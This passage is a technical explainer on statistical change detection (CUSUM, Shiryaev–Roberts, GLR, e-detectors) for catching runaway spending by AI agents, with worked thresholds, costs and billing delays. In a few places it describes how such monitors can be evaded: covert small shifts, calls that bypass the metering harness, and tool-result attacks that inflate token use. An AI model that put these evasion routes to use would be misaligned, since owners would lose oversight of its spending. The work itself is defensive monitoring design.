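with the natural logarithm. The sum has to reach a height of roughly log γ for false alarms to be rare enough, and it climbs by I per reading. Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, making false alarms ten times rarer adds 2.3/I readings. That is 4.6 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, 1.2 for a shift of two, and less than one for the doubled API calls.

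Reducing false alarms increases detection delay much more with a Shewhart limit than with a CUSUM. To reduce false alarms from one in 1,000 readings to one in 10,000, the owner has to raise the Shewhart limit from 3.09 to 3.72 standard deviations. The mean delay in catching a shift of one standard deviation then increases from about 55 readings to about 305. With a CUSUM, the same reduction in false alarms increases the mean delay from about 10 readings to 15.

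Halme and Koivunen checked the law by simulation, using normally distributed readings whose mean rises by half a standard deviation. I is then 0.125, so the delay should increase by eight readings for each unit of log γ, and the simulated delays followed a straight line with that slope. But the law assumes that the size of the change stays the same as γ grows. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) showed in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that an adversary who knows γ and chooses a small enough change can make the delay grow in proportion to γ itself.

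### Calculating the run lengths

The law leaves out a constant, so it is too rough for choosing a threshold. For γ = 931 and a shift of one standard deviation it gives 13.7 readings, when the true figure is 10.4. David Siegmund published a better approximation in 1985. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it in this form for the average run length (ARL), the mean number of readings before a CUSUM that starts at zero raises an alarm:

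ARL ≈ (e^(−2Db) + 2Db − 1) / (2D²)

In the formula for the average run length, D is the shift minus the allowance k, and b is h + 1.166. If D is zero, the average run length is b². The average run length is the average time to a false alarm when the shift is zero, and Lorden's worst-case mean delay when the shift is positive.

The sum moves in jumps and usually overshoots the threshold, and the added 1.166 corrects for this. When a detector watches a continuous signal, the sum cannot overshoot, so the expression is exact without the correction. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) gives formulas that confirm this.

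With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. If nothing has changed, D is −0.5 and the formula gives an average run length of (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or about 938 readings. After a shift of one standard deviation, D is 0.5 and the average run length is (0.002 + 6.166 − 1)/0.5, or 10.3 readings. With a Shewhart limit, each reading has the same chance p of exceeding the limit, so the average run length is 1/p. After a shift of one standard deviation, a reading exceeds the 3σ limit 2.3 per cent of the time, or once in 44 readings.

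The table compares the two detectors and includes CUSUM values that SAS, a maker of statistical software, computed with a more exact numerical method.

| Shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, Siegmund's formula | CUSUM, SAS | One-sided 3σ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 938 | 931 | 741 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 161 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 44.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

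The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the 3σ limit and still catches a shift of one standard deviation in a quarter of the time. The limit is faster only at three standard deviations, by about half a reading, and only because the CUSUM's allowance of k = 0.5 suits a smaller shift. With k = 1.5 and h = 1.9, the CUSUM takes 1,762 readings to raise a false alarm and 1.92 to catch a shift of three standard deviations, according to SAS, so it beats the 3σ limit on both counts. The 3σ limit, or Shewhart rule, is itself a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, as Bourazas notes, so it is the best choice for a shift of six standard deviations.

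SAS's figures also indicate how much an owner loses by misjudging the size of the runaway. The three CUSUMs have broadly similar false-alarm rates but suit shifts of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations respectively.

| Allowance and threshold | False alarm | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25, h = 8 | 737 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| k = 0.5, h = 5 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
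| k = 1, h = 2.5 | 716 | 68.2 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 1.9 |

Tuning a detector for a small runaway delays detection of a large one by a reading or two. Tuning it for a large runaway can more than double the delay in detecting a small one, from 29 readings to 68, because a shift of 0.5 is smaller than an allowance of 1.

An owner who doesn't want to calculate run lengths can use a guarantee from Halme and Koivunen. If the CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of log γ always keeps the average time to false alarm at γ or more. This threshold is higher than necessary. For γ = 1,000 and a shift of one standard deviation, it is 6.9, while the table in Bourazas's slides gives the necessary value as 5.07. The higher threshold adds nearly four readings to the delay.

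With the 3σ limit, the average time to a false alarm is 741 readings, but the chance of one in the first 100 readings is still about one in eight. Because the average is measured in readings, the time to a false alarm also depends on how often the owner takes a reading. The CUSUM's average of 938 readings is 39 days at one reading an hour but less than 16 hours at one a minute. A company that monitors a hundred agents hourly with the CUSUM would get a false alarm from one of them about every nine hours.

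### If the owner knows how often runaways begin

Lorden's approach makes no assumption about when the change will happen. Shiryaev's earlier, Bayesian approach treats the moment of change as random, with a distribution that the owner specifies in advance (the prior). In the simplest case, every reading has the same small probability ρ (rho) of being the first of a runaway. After each reading, the program updates the probability p that a runaway has begun:

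q_t = p_(t−1) + (1 − p_(t−1))ρ

p_t = q_t Λ_t / (q_t Λ_t + 1 − q_t)

The first line allows for a runaway that begins with the current reading, and the second applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio Λ. Shiryaev proved that, to minimise the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the mean delay, it is best to raise the alarm when p reaches a fixed level. If the owner sets the level at 95 per cent, the probability that the alarm is false is at most 5 per cent.

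Most owners would like this probability, which the CUSUM does not supply, but it depends heavily on ρ. In the 15-hour example, an owner who expects a runaway about once in 1,000 hours would calculate a probability of 36 per cent at hour 12. An owner who expects one every 50 hours would calculate 93 per cent from the same readings and, with the alarm level set at 95 per cent, would raise the alarm at hour 13. The first owner's probability would still be only 88 per cent at hour 15.

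No incident rate is available for agents, so ρ is a guess for now. A company with a long record of past runaways could estimate the prior from that record. *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, by Karunamuni and Zhang, investigates a similar approach, an empirical Bayes stopping time. An owner without such a record can let ρ shrink towards zero. The odds of a runaway, divided by ρ, then approach the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R, which needs no prior.

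Halme and Koivunen compared the CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts detector and two versions of Shiryaev's rule, with ρ set to 1/1,000 and 1/50. They set all four to average 1,000 readings before a false alarm. Every detector was slowest when the change came at the first reading, and the CUSUM had the shortest delay there, consistent with Moustakides's theorem. When the change came later, the other three were faster than the CUSUM. An agent that usually works normally for weeks before anything goes wrong is closer to the second case, so the theorem is not a decisive reason to prefer the CUSUM for it.

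### What the delay costs

If a runaway adds a constant amount to every reading, the average loss before the alarm is that amount multiplied by the mean delay. For the $4 agent, whose standard deviation is $1, an extra 50 cents an hour costs about $19 before the CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 detects it. An extra $1 an hour costs about $10, and an extra $2 or $3 costs about $8. With the 3σ limit, the losses for the same four overspends are about $81, $44, $13 and $6. The smaller overspends cost more in total because the delay increases faster than the hourly loss falls.

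When an agent's helpers start helpers of their own, the excess can double at regular intervals. Poor (1998), in *Quickest detection with exponential penalty for delay*, studied this kind of loss by replacing the plain count of d readings in Lorden's problem with

(β^d − 1) / (β − 1)

This is the sum 1 + β + β² + … + β^(d−1), which is the total loss in dollars if the first reading after the change costs an extra $1 and each later excess is β times the one before. As β approaches 1, the sum approaches d, the number of readings in the delay. When β is 2, a delay of four readings costs $15, six cost $63 and ten cost $1,023, compared with $4, $6 and $10 for a constant overspend of $1 per reading.

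Under such a penalty, two detectors with the same mean delay can have very different costs. One that always takes six readings loses $63. One that takes two readings half the time and ten the other half has the same mean delay but loses $513 on average. The CUSUM minimises the mean delay, so it does not specifically guard against occasional long delays, and Poor found that it can be "arbitrarily unfavorable" compared with the best detector for the exponential penalty.

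That detector is a CUSUM with a small modification. After every reading, the program adds log β to the sum as well as the log-likelihood ratio:

W_t = max(0, W_(t−1)) + ℓ(x_t) + log β

For normally distributed readings, this is equivalent to lowering the allowance from δ/2 to δ/2 − (log β)/δ. If the owner expects a shift of two standard deviations and losses that grow by half with each reading, the allowance falls from 1 to about 0.8. The threshold has to rise to keep the same rate of false alarms. With a lower allowance, the sum climbs more steadily after a change, so very long delays become less common, but so do very short ones.

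The modification fails when losses grow faster than evidence accumulates. For a shift of one standard deviation, the log-likelihood ratio lowers the sum by 0.5 per reading on average before the change, but if losses double with every reading, the program adds log 2, or 0.69, each time. The sum then rises even when the agent is behaving normally, so the detector eventually raises an alarm almost regardless of what the agent does.

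Poor's model assumes that the losses grow while the readings move to a new, steady level. This fits a case where the owner meters only the parent agent while its helpers multiply elsewhere. If the readings include all the spending, their growth reveals the runaway. If the $4 agent's excess is 25 cents in the first hour and doubles every hour, then, ignoring random variation, the CUSUM raises the alarm in the fifth hour, after a loss of $7.75. Raising the threshold to 10, which would produce a false alarm about once in 16 years, delays the alarm by only one hour and increases the loss to $15.75. The same increase in the threshold would delay the alarm for a constant $1 overspend by ten hours.

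*Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) proposes a CUSUM for growing signals, in which the likelihood ratio of each reading depends on how long ago the change is assumed to have started. An excess of $4 is then stronger evidence for a runaway that began five hours ago than for one that began an hour ago.

When overspending doubles every hour, late data increase the loss far more than a high threshold does. If the readings arrive three hours late, the constant overspend costs another $3. The loss from the doubling overspend rises from $7.75 to $63.75, because each hour of lag roughly doubles it.

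### Choosing the threshold by cost

In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan proposed choosing the settings of a control chart by minimising the total cost of running it. This approach, known as economic design, later spread to the CUSUM. A simplified version for an agent needs three estimates: the cost F of a false alarm, the cost c of each reading of delay, and the average number M of readings between runaways. If runaways are rare and short compared with normal operation, the average cost per reading is about

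F / ARL₀ + c × ARL₁ / M

where ARL₀ is the average time to false alarm and ARL₁ is the mean delay. For k = 0.5 and a shift of one standard deviation, Siegmund's formula makes ARL₀ roughly 2e^b and ARL₁ roughly 2(b − 1). Raising the threshold by one unit therefore adds two readings to every delay, but cuts the number of false alarms by almost two thirds. The cost is lowest where a further increase would save on false alarms exactly what it added in delay, which happens when (F/2)e^(−b) = 2c/M. Solving for the threshold gives

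h ≈ log( FM / 4c ) − 1.166

Suppose a false alarm about the $4 agent costs $20 of an engineer's time, and a runaway begins every 1,000 hours and wastes $1 an hour. Then FM/4c is 5,000 and the best threshold is about 7.35, well above the textbook value of 5. The table shows the average costs over 1,000 hours.

| Threshold h | Average time to false alarm (hours) | Mean delay (hours) | Cost of false alarms | Cost of delay | Total |
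|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | $169 | $6 | $175 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | $21 | $10 | $32 |
| 7.35 | 9,970 | 15.0 | $2 | $15 | $17 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20.3 | $0.14 | $20 | $20 |

Setting the threshold too low is expensive here, but setting it somewhat too high adds little cost. The estimates can also be rough, because only their logarithm matters. An owner who put the cost of a false alarm at $200 instead of $20 would choose a threshold of 9.65 and pay about $20 per 1,000 hours instead of $17. Cooper and Meyn (2024) found the same logarithmic pattern in a more general setting in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*. They minimised the mean delay plus κ (kappa) times the average amount by which an alarm comes too early. As κ increases, the best threshold grows approximately in proportion to log κ, even if the CUSUM adds up something other than the true log-likelihood ratio.

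A second agent spends $400 an hour with a standard deviation of $100, so a shift of one standard deviation wastes $100 an hour. If the engineer's time and the frequency of runaways are unchanged, the best threshold is about 2.75, with a false alarm roughly every four days and a mean delay of about six hours. The two agents' standardised readings may look identical, but the second agent's owner should tolerate far more false alarms. The Bayesian rule changes in the same direction. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that a heavier penalty for delay lowers the probability at which the observer should raise the alarm, so on any given stream of data the alarm comes no later than before.

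The earlier alarm is more likely to be false, according to *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*. An owner may not want to accept the full increase in false alarms, since engineers who investigate one every four days may stop taking alarms seriously. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay therefore set a minimum for the average time to false alarm and a maximum for the mean delay, and look for the cheapest settings within those limits. Their cost model, which Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986, is more detailed than the simplified version above. It includes the cost of taking each measurement, the time needed to find and repair a fault, and whether production continues during the search.

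M is the hardest of the three estimates to make. An owner who doesn't know how often runaways occur can instead start from the largest acceptable loss and work backwards. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, studied this reversed problem of fixing the required delay and minimizing false alarms. If the owner of the $4 agent is willing to lose $10 on average to an overspend of $1 an hour, the mean delay can be ten hours. Siegmund's formula then gives a threshold of 4.83 and a false alarm about every 33 days.

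## What to meter, and how real spending data strain the detectors

The run lengths calculated so far assume that readings arrive immediately, follow a bell curve and vary independently around a steady mean. An agent's spending rarely meets these conditions. Cloud companies report it hours late, it climbs during a task even when nothing is wrong, and a few expensive steps can make up much of the total. An owner can avoid some of these problems by metering the right thing, but has to accept slower detection to deal with the rest.

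### Choosing a signal

An owner can measure an agent's resource use in the harness or from the records of the model provider and the cloud company. The harness handles each model call and receives a token count with the reply, so it can record usage within seconds. The companies' records arrive later, but the agent normally can't access them.

| Signal | Soonest available | Can the agent alter it? | What it misses |
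|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per call | When the call returns | Yes, by splitting work into smaller calls | The number of calls, and purchases outside the model |
| Calls per minute | At once | Yes, by making fewer and larger calls | The cost of each call |
| Estimated dollars (tokens × list price) | When the call returns | Only by bypassing the harness or editing its log | Discounts, and purchases without a known price |
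| Billed dollars | Hours to a day later | No | Very little, but the news is old |
| Machine hours | Minutes after a rental request | Not in the cloud company's log | The size of the machines, and model calls |
| Number of sub-agents | When the harness starts one | Yes, by starting programs outside the harness | What each sub-agent spends |

An agent that holds the API key can call the provider without going through the harness. This could happen by accident, through a script the agent writes to speed up its work. The provider still counts those calls, so a gap between the provider's total and the harness's shows spending outside the harness.

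Outsiders can also shift spending to where a narrow meter won't register it. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks by someone who controls the results that an agent's tool returns. In one attack, the results contain requests for long analyses, which increase the model's output while its input stays ordinary. In another, the results stay small for the first few turns and then grow. A third spreads a loop of tool calls across several tools, so no single tool stands out.

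A total token count is a poor measure of spending because some tokens cost far more than others. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of the language model Kimi K3 on programming tasks, in which output made up 2.7 per cent of the tokens and 51.1 per cent of the cost. A fault that doubled the output would have raised the token count by less than 3 per cent and the bill by about half. The proportions depend on the model and its prices. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest cost for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was rereading text that the provider had already stored from earlier calls, even at a steep discount.

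Estimated spending in dollars is usually the best single signal. The harness multiplies the number of tokens of each kind by their list price, then adds the known prices of machines and paid services. The estimate can be off by a few per cent without harming detection, because a detector only looks for changes in the estimate.

### How late the bill arrives

AWS Cost Anomaly Detection checks for unusual bills about three times a day, using data that can be up to 24 hours old. It does not cover models from other companies, including Anthropic's Claude when customers use it through Amazon's Bedrock service, so it could miss a runaway made up entirely of Claude calls. In November 2025, it began comparing the latest 24 hours with equivalent periods on earlier days, instead of comparing unfinished calendar days with full ones (AWS, 2025). This change removes one source of delay but does not make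 the billing data arrive sooner.

The other large cloud companies have similar delays. Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* gives a typical lag of 8 to 24 hours for Azure. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that actual costs usually appear within a day but sometimes take longer. To enforce spending limits sooner, Google estimates costs from list prices. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) puts the remaining delay for Google's Gemini models at about ten minutes.

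Model providers can report token counts much sooner than costs. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* describes an older service that reports token use by the minute, usually within five minutes, but costs only by the day. A newer service, described in Anthropic's *Get Cost Over Time*, gives customers on the Enterprise plan their costs by the minute, but these can still arrive hours late. According to Anthropic's *Get started with the Claude Enterprise Analytics API*, the company refreshes the data every four hours, may take up to 24 hours to provide them, and can revise them for 30 days.

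### What the sampling interval costs

Even a perfect detector, which recognises a runaway from the first reading that contains any of it, has to wait for that reading. If a runaway begins at a random moment, the average wait is half the interval plus the reporting lag. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending about $833 a minute, so the wait alone would have cost:

| Source of readings | Interval | Lag | Average loss before the earliest possible alarm |
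|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | One call | Seconds | Tens of dollars |
| Provider's token counts | 1 minute | 5 minutes | $4,600 |
| Hourly totals | 1 hour | None | $25,000 |
| Cloud bill | 1 day | Up to a day | $50,000 |

With hourly totals, a runaway that starts just after the hour costs the full $50,000 before the detector receives any data on it, regardless of the threshold.

More frequent readings do not detect small overspends any sooner, however. The $4 agent spends 6.7 cents a minute on average, with a standard deviation of 12.9 cents if its costs vary independently from minute to minute. A rise to $5 an hour adds an average of 1.7 cents a minute, or 0.13 standard deviations. To keep false alarms at one every 39 days, the owner now needs an average of about 56,000 readings between them. Siegmund's formula then gives an allowance of 0.065, a threshold of 46.6 and a mean delay of 620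 minutes. That is 10.3 hours, the same as with hourly readings, because sixty one-minute readings contain as much evidence of the rise as one hourly reading.

The benefit appears when jumps are large. The new threshold is about $6. The accounting agent would cross it in its first minute, and the DN42 agent, which spends $4.50 a minute, would cross it in its second.

### Why a healthy agent's costs grow

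Resending the task history makes each call longer than the last, as noted earlier, and every call also repeats the first prompt. Let P be the length of that prompt in tokens, and let T be the number of tokens that each step adds to the history. Call n then reads P + (n − 1)T tokens. Adding this up over N calls gives the total that Zhang and colleagues use:

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If an agent's prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, 20 calls use 20 × 5,000 + 190 × 2,000 = 480,000 input tokens, and 40 calls use 40 × 5,000 + 780 × 2,000 = 1,760,000. Doubling the number of calls multiplies the token count by 3.7, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed.

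Zhang and colleagues checked this mechanism by adding about 400 tokens of padding to the results of a document search. When they padded only the first result, each of the next three calls read 404 to 407 more tokens than in a clean run. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812, then 1,214. The test had only six usable sessions, but the numbers match the formula almost exactly.

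Discounts for stored text slow the growth in dollar costs. If rereading costs a tenth of the normal price, call 20 in the example costs as much as 6,100 new tokens and call 40 as much as 10,100, so the cost per call still rises by about two thirds.

A detector with a fixed baseline flags this growth as a runaway. If the owner estimates the baseline from the first ten calls in the example, the mean is 14,000 tokens and the standard deviation is about 6,060. Call 11 reads 25,000 tokens, which is 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and later calls read more. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 raises a false alarm at call 14, and the 3σ limit raises one at call 15.

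The owner can remove the trend by monitoring the growth per call, which is the input length of one call minus that of the previous call. In the example, this growth stays at 2,000 tokens however long the task runs. It jumps when a tool returns an unusually long result, and it turns negative when the harness condenses the history. The detector should skip the condensing step.

Growth in the history adds more tokens early in a task than late, because every later call rereads it. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact amount by dividing a run into segments. If segment A lengthens the history by g tokens and segment B then makes n calls, B reads n × g more tokens than it would have if the history had not grown. In a task of 40 calls, a 10,000-token document that enters the history after call 5 adds 350,000 tokens of rereading, while the same document entering after call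 35 adds 50,000. A detector that weights growth by the number of calls still to come would rank the two events correctly, but the owner has to guess that number.

A detector can also compare each call with the same-numbered call in earlier runs. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to judge how a small model's reasoning is progressing. For costs, suppose 99 normal runs reached call 20 and four of them spent at least as much on it as the current run. The current run's score is (1 + 4)/(99 + 1), or 5 per cent. The comparison becomes less reliable at high call numbers, because few normal runs last that long and those that do are probably the hard ones.

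Both methods can miss an agent that keeps repeating a failed action. Each attempt may add the same short error message to the agent's history, so the history grows by a normal amount per call and each call has a normal cost for its position in the run. The total cost still rises with the square of the number of calls. Only the number of calls is abnormal, so the owner also needs to monitor calls per completed task.

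### How much runs of the same task differ

Spending still varies widely after the trend is removed. Bai and colleagues gave 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, to agents built on eight models, with four attempts at each bug. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used as much as 30 times the tokens. Costs also varied most between attempts on the bugs that were most expensive on average.

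*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment with ten attempts at each task. The attempt that used the most input tokens typically used 2.5 times as many as the one that used the fewest, and the ratio exceeded 2 in about 72 per cent of the groups of attempts.

Smékal measured the spread more precisely, with 15 repeats of every combination of task, instructions and thinking effort. The median geometric standard deviation was 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. More detailed instructions made the runs cheaper but no more consistent.

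These three results agree surprisingly well. If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, a geometric standard deviation of 1.34 implies that the most expensive of four runs costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten about 2.5 times as much. But a ratio of 30 between two runs would be practically impossible under that curve, so the extreme runs must have some other explanation. Bai and colleagues found that agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files in their more expensive runs, and that spending beyond a moderate level did not make them more accurate. Some of the supposedly normal variation may therefore consist of small runaways. Differences between tasks add more variation unless the owner adjusts the baseline for difficulty.

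### What skew and correlation do to false alarms

If the logarithms of run costs are normally distributed, Smékal's geometric standard deviation of 1.34 implies an ordinary standard deviation of 30 per cent of the mean and a 3σ limit of 1.98 times the median cost. One run in 102 would exceed that limit, compared with one in 741 if the costs themselves were normally distributed, so the skew makes false alarms about seven times as frequent.

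Readings within a run can be more skewed than totals for whole runs. In one run that Bai and colleagues traced call by call, the cost of rereading the history climbed smoothly except for spikes whenever the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote a long reply. The exponential distribution is a simple stand-in for readings that are mostly small and occasionally large. The table gives the average number of readings until a false alarm when the owner has set both detectors for independent, normally distributed costs.

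| What the costs are really like | 3σ limit | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 741 | 938 |
| Exponential and independent | 55 | 186 |
| Normal, but each reading occurs twice in a row | 1,482 | 138 |
| Normal and independent, but with twice the standard deviation | 15 | 27 |

The CUSUM adds several readings together, which evens out some of the skew. If costs are exponentially distributed, the owner has to raise the threshold from 5 to about 7.7 to restore the original false-alarm rate. After a shift of one standard deviation, the sum climbs by half a unit per reading, so the higher threshold delays the alarm by about five readings.

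Correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose every job takes the agent two hours and costs the same amount in each hour. The CUSUM then counts each expensive job twice, although the second hour adds no new information. This makes it equivalent to a CUSUM with one reading per job and a threshold of only 2.5, which averages 69 jobs, or 138 hours, between false alarms. The 3σ limit applies to each reading separately, so the repetition only makes its false alarms come in pairs, with longer gaps between pairs.

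The last row matters when an agent moves to more expensive work. In Smékal's data, the standard deviation of task cost rose almost in proportion to the mean. Casolari, Colajanni and Lo Presti met the same difficulty with processor, disk and network use in *Runtime state change detector of computer system resources under non stationary conditions*. They found no stable reference value for a CUSUM to measure against, and the CUSUM's performance at any fixed threshold worsened quickly as the standard deviation grew.

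An owner can widen the limits to allow for correlation, but alarms then come later. *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Shewhart-RZ Control Chart* (2021) gives figures for a chart that monitors the ratio of two measurements, with limits set to average 200 samples between false alarms. In one setting, with five measurements per sample, the chart takes 11.2 samples to detect a 10 per cent rise when the correlation between successive measurements is 0.1, and 48.2 samples when it is 0.7.

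### Logarithms, counts and residuals

The simplest remedy for skew is to take the logarithm of each cost before standardising it. Because absolute spread is nearly proportional to cost in Smékal's data, the logarithms vary by about the same amount for cheap and expensive work. For a detector that compares single readings with a limit, taking logarithms only moves the limit. Three standard deviations in logarithms correspond to 2.4 times the median cost, or 4.4 standard deviations in dollars, and false alarms return to one in 741 readings.

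A CUSUM of logarithms detects moderate increases a little more slowly than a CUSUM of dollars. With a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, a 30 per cent rise in cost is a shift of 1.0 standard deviations in dollars but 0.9 in logarithms. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, taking logarithms raises the mean delay from 10.3 readings to 12.4. A cost of 100 times the usual amount still gives a standardised reading of nearly 16 and triggers an immediate alarm. Taking logarithms does not remove correlation, and if some readings are zero, it requires adding a small constant to every reading.

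Counting calls instead of adding up their costs also removes the skew from a few expensive calls. To detect a rise from 10 to 20 calls a minute, the Poisson version of the CUSUM adds each minute's count and subtracts 14.4. But agents tend to make calls in bursts. Suppose each step triggers three calls at once. The detector then counts one event as three, and every log-likelihood ratio is three times too large. A threshold of 6.9, which should guarantee an average of at least 1,000 minutes between false alarms, guarantees only 10. The owner can correct this by counting steps, but there are only a third as many steps as calls, so the detection delay rises from about 1.8 minutes to 5.4 by Lorden's approximation.

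For correlated readings the usual remedy is to predict each reading from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors, which statisticians call residuals. If successive standardised readings have a correlation of 0.7, the best simple prediction is 0.7 times the last reading, and the residual is

e_t = z_t − 0.7 z_(t−1)

These residuals are independent if the model is correct, so the usual thresholds apply again. But the prediction adapts to a runaway. If spending rises by one standard deviation and stays there, the first residual rises by the full amount, but each later one rises by only 0.3 of it, because the prediction now includes the other 0.7. The residuals' standard deviation is 0.71 times that of spending, so the lasting shift is 0.42 residual standard deviations. A CUSUM tuned to a shift of that size, with 938 readings between false alarms, takes about 40 readings to detect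 it. With independent costs, detecting the same increase in spending takes about 10.

Run lengths are also harder to calculate when readings are correlated. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) sets up equations with two variables instead of one and solves them by simulation.

A very accurate forecast can make a detector useless if the forecast already includes the growth the detector is meant to catch. Ouyang and colleagues' program predicts a call's total tokens once the harness has assembled the request, with an average error of about 65 tokens for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified. It can do this because the input is usually most of the total, and its length is known by then. If the history grew to ten times its normal size, the residuals would stay small because the forecast would be based on the longer history. To detect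 growing context, an owner has to compare token use with a forecast from before the growth began.

### When the size of the runaway is unknown

The CUSUM's allowance depends on the size of the shift that the owner expects. The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) estimates the shift from the data instead. For n standardised readings since a possible starting point, the evidence for a shift of δ is δ times their sum, minus nδ²/2. The δ that makes this largest is the mean of the readings. Substituting it gives

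G_t = max over starting points of (sum of readings since the start)² / (2n)

G includes only starting points from which the readings have a positive sum, since a runaway raises costs. In the earlier 15-hour example, the readings for hours 7 to 12 add up to 8.1, so G at hour 12 is 8.1²/(2 × 6), or 5.5. The estimated shift is 8.1/6, or 1.35 standard deviations. The CUSUM, tuned for a shift of 1, was 5.1 at that hour.

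The GLR therefore avoids the long delays of a badly tuned CUSUM, but it needs a higher threshold for the same rate of false alarms, because searching over every shift as well as every starting point makes a high value more likely by chance. It also needs more computation. It has no simple recursion, and Casolari and colleagues note that the work per reading grows with the length of the record, although the owner can limit it by considering only recent starting points. The GLR does not protect against skew either. Casolari and colleagues report that both the GLR and the CUSUM produce many more false detections as the variance of the data increases.

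### Ranks

Rank-based charts use only the order of the readings, not their amounts. The simplest version records whether each reading is above the normal median. If nothing has changed, half the readings will be above it on average, whatever the distribution of costs, so skew cannot affect the rate of false alarms.

If readings follow a bell curve and their mean rises by one standard deviation, the chance of a reading above the median rises from 50 to 84 per cent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.26 per reading, compared with 0.5 for the full data, so the delay roughly doubles. The penalty is greater for large jumps, because a reading contributes at most log 2, or 0.69, however far it exceeds the median. A threshold of 6.9 therefore requires at least ten readings, while an ordinary CUSUM needs only one. At one reading a minute, the accounting agent would have spent $8,300 over those ten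 readings.

Comparing each reading with a larger set of normal ones reduces this loss. A normal reading has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding all of 99 stored costs, so a reading that does can contribute as much as log 100, or 4.6. Two such readings would be enough. But the owner has to collect the 99 normal readings first, and a $20 hour still counts the same as a $20,000 hour if both exceed all 99.

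### E-detectors

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) use the actual amounts and still guarantee a minimum average time to false alarm, without assuming a particular distribution. Their method applies to many kinds of data, including yes-or-no and bounded readings. For spending, it can be pictured as a bet against the claim that the agent's average cost is at most $4 an hour.

Before every hour the owner stakes one new dollar and also leaves all previous winnings on the table. After an hour that costs x dollars, everything on the table is multiplied by

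L = 1 + c(x − 4), with c between 0 and 0.25

A $4 hour leaves the money unchanged, an expensive hour increases it and a cheap one reduces it. Because costs are never negative and c is at most 0.25, L is never negative either. If the claim is true, L averages at most 1, so the bet makes no profit on average. The amount on the table follows the same recursion as the Shiryaev–Roberts detector:

M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × L_t, with M_0 = 0

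If nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 hours. Without a change, the bettor cannot expect to hold more than the total staked, whatever rule decides when to stop. If T is the hour of the alarm, the total staked by then is T dollars, so the average of M_T is at most the average of T. The owner raises the alarm when M reaches 1,000, so M_T is at least 1,000, and the average of T must be too. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the cost distribution, so it holds however skewed the costs are.

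This generality makes the detector slower to raise an alarm. With c = 0.25, L is x/4. If spending rises to $5 an hour with a standard deviation of $1, the logarithm of L averages about 0.20, compared with 0.5 for the true log-likelihood ratio. By Lorden's approximation, the delay is about 34 hours instead of 14. If spending jumps to $20 an hour, M takes the values 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905 in successive hours, so the alarm comes in the fifth hour, whereas a CUSUM raises it in the first. A single hour that costs $50,000 still sets off the alarm by itself.

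With c = 0.25, a single hour without spending erases all the evidence, while a small c makes the detector slow to react to large jumps. In Shin and colleagues' framework, the owner can run several bets at once and average them. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the average is itself an e-detector, so the guarantee still holds. With five values of c, the best of them has to reach at most 5,000 instead of 1,000. This adds at most log 5, or 1.6, to the evidence required, which takes about eight more hours to gather at 0.20 per hour.

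The guarantee requires L to average at most 1, given everything that has happened so far. The agent with two-hour jobs violates this condition, because a $6 hour is often followed by another. The owner can replace the $4 in the formula with a forecast for each hour, and lower the maximum c to match, but the guarantee then depends on the forecast's accuracy.

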